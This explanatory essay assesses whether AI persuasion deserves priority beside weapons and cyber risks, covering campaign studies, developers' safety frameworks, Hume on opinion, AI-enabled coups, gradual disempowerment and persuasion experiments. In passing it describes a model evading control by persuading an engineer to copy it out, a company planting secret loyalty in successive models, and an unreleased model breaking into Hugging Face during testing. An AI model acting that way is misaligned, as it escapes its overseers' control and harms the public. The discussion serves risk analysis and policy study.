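Tiny effects can still decide elections. If a campaign contacted five million people and persuaded one in 800, it would gain 6,250 votes, many times the margin in Florida in 2000. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per net vote, so a $5 million campaign would gain 25,000 votes, or 37,500 if its advertisement were 50% more effective. Their simulations suggest that the choice of advertisement could easily settle a close race. This mainly helps campaigns with enough money to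 show the better advertisement widely.

The sceptics can accept this arithmetic. Kalla and Broockman never claimed that campaigns don't matter, and they note that canvassers can win more votes by getting existing supporters to the polls. In North Carolina in 2016, the same group raised turnout by nearly two points. Many things can also tip a nearly tied race, so tipping one is far from the mass control of opinion that Amodei fears.

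Kalla and Broockman's own research found an exception that is harder to square with their view. Their brief *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) reports that Working America used early experiments to find persuadable groups of voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. In the main article, they caution that such results could be flukes and that few campaigns can afford the method. If language models made the experiments and the conversations much cheaper, more campaigns could afford it.

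Single-message studies may also miss influence that builds up. Kalla and Broockman concede that many effects too small to detect could add up to something important. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole eight-month social media campaign, which spent $8.9 million in 2020 urging voters in five battleground states to reject Donald Trump and support Joe Biden. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout among the two million people in the study. This is evidence against a large cumulative effect on whether people vote, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed sides.

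Simon also points to experience. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. That counts against the most alarming forecasts, but nobody would have noticed a half-point shift from the results alone, and the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

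None of this evidence covers the long relationships that Barnes had in mind. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered chatbots that befriend people in large numbers and then feed them misinformation, but they called the idea entirely speculative and left it out of their argument. Averages over thousands of voters also do not show how well a persuader would do with the head of one company, who might hear the arguments in private, with no rival persuader in the room.

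## The view that weapons and cyberattacks should come first

Developers have limited staff and time for safety work, so they have to choose which risks to prepare for first. Someone can believe that an AI might talk the head of a company into a disastrous decision and still think that pathogens and hacking should come first. To defend that view, they need to show that those harms are worse, or that precautions against them do more good.

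This ranking is easiest to see in *safety frameworks*, the rules developers publish on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each from low to critical. For persuasion, "medium" meant a model could write about as persuasively as a typical news article, and "critical" meant it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. By April 2025 the company's recent models had reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

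That month OpenAI replaced the framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm | Passes: propaganda could help start a massacre or a war |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: tests measure attitudes, not riots |
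| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Passes in the worst cases |
| Net new | Nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | Doubtful: propaganda is old, but a personal persuader for every citizen is new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it | Usually fails: most of the feared damage is slow, and opponents can argue back |

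OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

The company relies on other measures to address persuasion. When it dropped the category, it kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits manipulating political views. Its staff look for and disrupt influence operations, and it supports state laws that would help people trace the source of AI-made content.

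Most of these measures take effect after release. When OpenAI tracks a capability, it must test each major new model for it, and it can't release a model that reaches the "high" threshold without adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't require such tests for persuasion, so OpenAI wouldn't have to check whether its next model was twice as persuasive as the last.

Some critics objected to the removal. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies. That fits the company's explanation, but it doesn't account for OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion off the 2025 framework's second list, *research categories*, as well. This list is for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it is partly meant for risks that are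 hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats there and promised to work on better ways of measuring everything on the list.

OpenAI's decision to track self-improvement is also hard to reconcile with its decision to drop persuasion. A model that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks this ability because very rapid progress could have consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to repair. Self-improvement is therefore a risk factor, as Kokotajlo said persuasion was. OpenAI could answer that self-improvement might make its oversight of every other danger fail, whereas worse public debate would only make those dangers harder to manage, but this is a difference of degree, though possibly a large one.

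Since then, the pressure to change the framework has come from hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and another, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has the same three tracked categories.

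### Google, Europe and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, by adding a *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Critical capability levels mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and severe harm could reasonably follow. That version dates from April 2026 and was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July.

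Before releasing such a model, Google would need a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends the same protection against theft as for a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It advises against more expensive security for manipulation, because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. In its written policy, Google therefore treats manipulation much like weapons and cyberattacks. The main difference is that it calls the manipulation level exploratory and warns that this level may change substantially.

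Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI signed, so its rules cover persuasion again, now as "harmful manipulation". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The framework describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before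 it. The company now has to consider manipulation, but it still hasn't defined a level of persuasive ability that would stop a release.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough. Anthropic has signed the EU's code too, so it has to assess manipulation anyway.

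### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, has no category for manipulation. It requires large developers to publish how they assess *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

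- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The numbers are low compared with the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI specifies, but the list of acts excludes most persuasion. If a political party used a model to write propaganda that set off a civil war, thousands of people might die, but the model would not have done anything on the list.

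Persuasion could still meet the definition as a means to one of the listed acts. The law counts theft by false pretences, so a model that swindled investors out of more than $1 billion without human oversight might qualify, if a court treated the whole fraud as one incident. Californian criminal law treats someone who advises and encourages a murder as guilty of it, so a model that talked a follower into bombing a stadium might qualify too. A model could also evade control by persuading an engineer to copy it to an outside computer, but this would count only if it led to the deaths or losses the law requires. A model that lawfully changed how a whole country votes would not count.

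### Permanence and speed

Nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading. OpenAI thinks a model able to help an expert create a new pathogen comparable to the most dangerous known ones could lead to millions of deaths, with few defences available. People who have been persuaded of something can change their minds again, and in the field experiments Kalla and Broockman described, most of the early effect of campaigning had faded by election day. Even a small chance of a pandemic might therefore deserve more attention than a large chance of temporary confusion, although comparing the two properly would require estimates of how likely each is.

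But a belief can do harm if it lasts just long enough for someone to act on it. An officer who believes for ten minutes that enemy missiles are on their way may launch his own. A party that wins one election by deception can change the rules for the next. OpenAI's last criterion requires harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so even slow persuasion would meet it if the result was a government that nobody could remove.

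A cyberattack can be over before the victim notices, whereas a propaganda campaign that takes years gives journalists, courts and rival parties time to answer it. This difference in speed is a good reason to prepare for cyberattacks in advance, but a weaker reason to ignore persuasion. Extra time only helps if people notice that something is wrong, and they might not notice the accidental drift that worries Altman. Some persuasion is also fast, such as a false rumour that starts a bank run within hours.

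### Thresholds and tests

Developers can test hacking ability by letting a model try to hack something. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the hardest simulated company network the institute had ever built. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the attempts were independent, its true success rate under those conditions is very likely at least 78%, because a lower rate would give less than about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

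The result shows a high level of skill, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because the conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. OpenAI has rules for handling models with this level of skill. It paused work on Astra in August, when it found that the model might have reached the critical threshold. In September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains, it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that threshold, with stronger protections against harmful use.

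Persuasion can be tested too, though the tests give a less clear answer. Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison group that used no AI. It then measured their attitudes again and looked at what they did.

How many people such a test needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly

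**n = 15.7 × (s/d)²**

where s is the standard deviation of people's attitudes. If s is 30 points on a 100-point scale, a ten-point effect requires about 140 people per group, while a one-point effect requires about 14,000. A developer could therefore detect a dramatic jump in persuasiveness fairly cheaply, and would mainly struggle to tell small improvements apart.

Measuring a change in attitudes is much easier than estimating the damage it would cause, since no researcher can ethically test whether a model could start a riot. Weapons tests also rely on inference. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful help at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, and has to infer how much that help would add to the danger. The inference is more reliable for weapons because good technical advice removes a known obstacle, while a political advertisement that does well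 in a survey may persuade hardly anyone outside it.

The written thresholds for manipulation and biology both require people to judge whether a model has reached them. Google's level for manipulation depends on the word "substantially", and OpenAI's high threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Google could adopt a number for manipulation, such as a ten-point effect that lasts for a month. It would then have to explain why ten points is dangerous and nine is not, which is difficult without knowing how attitudes turn into harm.

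### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Few honest people need instructions for making a biological weapon, so a developer loses little by withholding them. But almost everyone who writes wants to persuade somebody. Doctors want patients to get vaccinated, and lawyers want to win their cases. Making models less persuasive would weaken dissidents as well as the governments they oppose, and the governments could hire more human writers to compensate.

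Limits on persuasion would also give whoever enforces them power over political argument. A government could use them against its critics by ruling their messages too persuasive, and a company could favour the causes its managers liked. Either would create the kind of central control over opinion that people fear from AI. American law also makes such limits difficult to impose. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

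Google and the EU partly avoid this problem by treating manipulation, rather than persuasion, as the risk. But someone still has to tell the two apart, which is hardest when every sentence is true and the writer deceives by leaving things out. Rules against particular conduct, such as inventing people or hiding who paid for a campaign, are easier to apply because nobody has to judge the opinions involved. These rules wouldn't stop a company from slanting the answers of a popular chatbot that it openly owns.

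The free-speech objection is strong against limits on what models may argue, but much weaker against testing. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is and publish the result without restricting what anyone says. OpenAI did almost the opposite in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion but kept its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, which applies to honest campaigners as well as dishonest ones.

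## The view that words and force depend on each other

An older line of political philosophy holds that persuasion and weapons each need the other to work, whereas arguments about which deserves more attention treat them as rivals. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". People who promise to keep the peace may profit from breaking the promise, and each knows that the others may too. Unless some power can punish cheats, whoever keeps the agreement is in danger.

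The sword in this argument belongs to a ruler, and Hobbes thought that people create a ruler by agreeing with one another to obey. No ruler can punish a whole nation alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He argued that the governed are always stronger, so rulers, even tyrants, have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

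Hume used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that government is useful, that their ruler has a right to rule, and that they have a right to their property. He treated fear as secondary because a tyrant can overpower only a few people by himself. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his orders, so his power can rest on what each person presumes the others think. A guard who hates the emperor may still obey if he expects the other guards to obey.

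The same mechanism helps small groups overthrow governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. A group that small can win only if the rest of the army stays out, which it may do if it believes the coup has already succeeded.

If Hobbes and Hume are both right, words keep the guards loyal, and the guards enforce the ruler's words on everyone else. A persuader who wants power should therefore care more about the guards than the crowd. But even a ruler with loyal guards can't make people accept everything. In another essay, Hume observed that the sultan could take any subject's life or fortune but couldn't impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack individuals. A ruler whose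 power depends on one opinion can't easily change another that people hold just as firmly.

### Dictators who prefer to be popular

Some modern dictators rely on opinion far more than Hume's emperor did. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers who stay in power by convincing citizens that their government is competent, rather than by terrorising them as earlier dictators did. Its examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Vladimir Putin in Russia.

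In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) model a public that can't see directly whether its ruler is competent. The public judges by living standards, state propaganda and what a better-informed elite tells it, and it revolts if it decides that the ruler is incompetent. The ruler can prevent a revolt through propaganda, censorship, buying off the elite and equipping the police, but all four use up money that could have raised living standards.

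Citizens can reason correctly and still be fooled. Suppose half of all rulers are competent, and the economy has a bad year under 20% of competent rulers and 60% of incompetent ones. After a bad year, the chance that the ruler is competent is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Now suppose competent rulers can always show that foreigners caused the trouble, and a third of incompetent rulers can fake the same evidence. Half of the rulers who present this evidence are then competent, so citizens who see it should raise their estimate from 25% to 50%. If every incompetent ruler could fake the evidence, the estimate would stay at 25%. Better tools for propaganda could therefore make propaganda less effective, provided citizens know how common the tools are.

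Open violence spoils this strategy because it suggests that the ruler can't govern well enough to be popular. To find out whether dictators had become less violent, Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to collect data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a nondemocracy for at least five years. They grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took office:

| Share of leaders | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
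|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| First came to power by election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The last group has only 32 leaders, so 28% is nine of them. But the fall in violence is probably real, since human rights groups find out about more abuses than they used to.

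Because a fall in violence doesn't prove that manipulation replaced it, Guriev and Treisman also examined speeches and opinion polls. Words linked to violence made up 1.41% of the speeches of seven openly repressive dictators, 0.51% of those of five informational autocrats and 0.65% of those of six democratic leaders. The polls, by Gallup, covered more than 120 countries. Where censorship was heaviest, people with a university education were almost 8 percentage points less likely than others to believe that their media were free. There was no such gap where the press was free. University-educated people also approved less of authoritarian leaders. These findings fit the theory, although education is a rough measure of who belongs to the informed elite, and a gap of 8 points means that many other citizens noticed the censorship too.

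These rulers keep force in reserve and try to hide it when they use it. When communist students occupied schools in Singapore, Lee cut off the water and electricity and told their parents that dysentery was going to spread. Fujimori's intelligence chief rejected a suggestion to threaten the owner of a television station with death. Instead, he took away the owner's citizenship so that rules against foreign ownership would force him out of the business.

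Open violence is risky, but it often works. In 46 cases between 1989 and 2011, governments killed more than 25 people while suppressing unarmed protests. The killings led to more protest in 30% of these cases and to defections from the security forces in 17%. A ruler who is failing to persuade the public may accept those risks. After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish government detained tens of thousands of people. Russia has also changed since Guriev and Treisman wrote. After invading Ukraine in 2022, its government made it a crime to spread what it calls false information about the army, with sentences of up to 15 years.

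### Text that gives orders

People also use the pen to give orders, as Cardinal Richelieu did, and orders join words and force most directly. An order to fire is text, and so is a list of targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military produced much of that text with Palantir's Maven Smart System software.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Users can ask for lists of targets, such as radar stations or senior commanders, ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon, and a commander selects the attack on the screen. Afterwards, it can use the damage reports to draw up a new list within minutes. Anthropic's model Claude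 has been part of the system since late 2024. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about one every four minutes. Many officers can work at once, so we can't infer from this average how long anyone spent checking a target.

On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, while American reports put the number of children at 120 or more. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016, according to satellite images cited by Air Force Times. An analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but The Decoder reports that the note was missed and that the military's systems weren't connected. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had also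 bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence because they were in a hurry to supply targets (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*).

Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary military assessment in which the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised properly. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays these findings under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which mentions only AI as a cause.

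Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Investigators submitted a first version of their report in April, Cohen writes, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by September. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Maven or Claude selected the school or merely passed on an old entry.

Such mistakes don't require AI. The American government blamed outdated maps after its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But faster software may change how much checking people do. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become a formality because officers trust whatever the machine recommends. A database entry could then lead to a strike without anyone having to persuade an officer to approve it.

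### Soldiers who need no persuading

Maven speeds up the work of people who give and carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues consider what would happen if AI replaced those people. Today anyone planning a coup must persuade soldiers to join, and soldiers often refuse. A machine that obeys one person removes that obstacle. The worry is older than language models. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to seize the government.

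Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier:

- *Singular loyalty.* A head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Their makers also train them to follow the law, but nobody settles what they should do when an order is illegal.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company has its models build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which passes it on until such systems run the army's weapons.
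- *Exclusive access.* A few people control AI that is much better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy, weapons design and persuasion. They could take over the army's robots or secretly build their own.

All three need AI much more capable than the models of 2025, and the first two also need governments or armies to use it widely. Armies have good reasons to be careful about doing so. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition with rival states could rush them, and that a plotter would need to control only part of the army if the rest stayed out.

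Persuasion would still matter in some of these coups, though its targets would change. A plotter could use AI to search for legal arguments that would get military robots to accept an unlawful order, including loopholes that no human officer would take seriously. Plotters could also hack the AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell all of them that the coup already has broad support, so that the AI creates the presumed opinion of others that Hume described.

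Human soldiers are a less reliable safeguard than this argument may suggest. Grewal (2024) argues in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that when a president tries to seize extra power, the danger is often that the army obeys too readily. Robots that refused illegal orders could in principle be safer than such an army. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to take over. Someone would still have to decide which orders are illegal, and armies may not trust a machine to do that in a crisis.

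### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people. Voting and shopping give people some control, but the need for their work may give them more. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, and one that depends on soldiers can't treat the soldiers' families too badly.

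AI could weaken this dependence in all three systems:

- *Economy.* Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States. If AI does their jobs, they lose wages and with them the power to decide what companies produce.
- *Culture.* An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas without human believers, that limit disappears.
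- *State.* Governments could tax AI companies instead of workers, and automate the police and the courts.

Kulveit and colleagues question the common hope that one system will correct another, for example that the state will share out the profits of AI. They argue that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Nobody has to plan this, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

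They compare the result with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to please taxpayers. The comparison supports their argument only partly. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, though they might not survive the loss of several at once.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could set off strikes or bring to power a government that restricts AI. Both are easier while employers and armies still need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome much of this resistance, but they can't show how quickly.

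### When force no longer needs willing people

Hume's argument depends on the governed being stronger than their rulers. If an army of machines obeyed one person, that person would be stronger than the governed and would not have to win over the guards or the crowd. The proverb would still be true for anyone who could type an order to the machines, but not for people who had only arguments.

Dictators might then care less about being popular. The rulers Guriev and Treisman describe avoid open terror partly because it is expensive and can make soldiers defect, and robots would reduce both problems. AI also makes propaganda cheaper, so a ruler might use more terror and more propaganda. Persuasion would matter most before the robots were in place, while someone still had to convince generals, legislators and engineers to hand over control.

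In 2026, using force still requires some people's cooperation. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to help with autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Olson (2026) reports in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that Central Command still used Claude in the strikes on Iran, hours after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it, because replacing it would take months. The Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. A supplier that refuses can therefore cause delay and expense, but it can't stop the work if a rival is willing to do it.

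## How persuasive language models are in experiments

Each of the four views assumes something about how far a language model can change people's minds, and since 2024 researchers have tested this on more than 100,000 people. In most of the studies, participants rate their agreement with a statement, chat by text with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rate the statement again. A comparison group chats about something harmless or watches an unrelated video.

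### Against human persuaders

Early studies suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models directly with human persuaders. On average, the models did better by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, that is a difference of 0.6 points.

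The results behind that average varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, not chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. A statistical analysis of the 12 comparisons found that models did better in conversation, but it also ranked GPT-3 above its successor GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

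Newer models have since been more persuasive than expert humans in live conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten proposals for British policy, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

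The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change strangers' minds, and selected the best. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the topics. They also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

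| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best laypeople from the tournament | £24 an hour, four days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

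In every group except the first, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

No individual matched the AI average either. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AIs. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

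The chat rules put the humans at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a professional canvasser texting voters could paste in prepared answers.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about policy may be easier to change than opinions about candidates. Lin and colleagues tested the latter in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The conversations moved people by about 2 to 3 points. The model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, *AI chatbots are reshaping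 political persuasion*, 2025). For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues found that video advertisements in the 2020 presidential race had an average effect of 0.8 points.

The effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland. The researchers surveyed more than 1,500 voters in Canada and more than 2,100 in Poland in the last week or two before national elections, according to Science in Poland. The effect was larger still in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

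The small American effect and the large one in Massachusetts fit the sceptics' account, since by late 2024 nearly every American had a view of Trump, while few probably had a settled view on psychedelics. The Canadian and Polish results fit it less well. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election voters have already heard most of what they want to know, yet a few minutes with a chatbot moved Canadian and Polish voters quite a lot.

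Kalla has since found large effects, though in surveys and not in the field. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and two issues: a higher minimum wage, and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the models by 20.3. The models may have done better partly because they had more time, as the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical conversation ran to seven turns. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points and the video by an estimated 5.9. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because the video failed to load.

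In their second experiment, from November 2025, each model argued against the participant's own position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 percentage points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Because every participant started out opposed to the model's position, these figures are close to persuasion rates, but for survey answers rather than votes. The models ranked in the same order on both issues, though their margins of error overlap widely on immigration.

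### What makes a model persuasive

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which later appeared in *Science*. They had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models, and varied one thing at a time:

| Change | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
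| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size and differ mainly in *post-training*, the further training that turns a program that predicts text into an assistant. OpenAI's update therefore added more persuasiveness than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

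The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive model that no company could withdraw.

Personal data mattered much less than many people fear. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But any conversation is tailored to some extent, because the model replies to what the person has just written. The two teams disagree on whether conversation itself helps. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues, in a much larger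 study, found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Telling models to use facts worked better than seven other strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. It also led models to make more claims. The newer GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 checkable claims in a conversation to more than 25. This suggested that models persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly.

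Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways in 2026. First, they tried to make humans more like the AI by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). They were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment before coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after.

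A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and the slow and fast AIs differed in length and speed as well as in number of claims. Each claim might add to the effect, or having more claims might raise the odds that one suits the listener or give the impression of a strong case.

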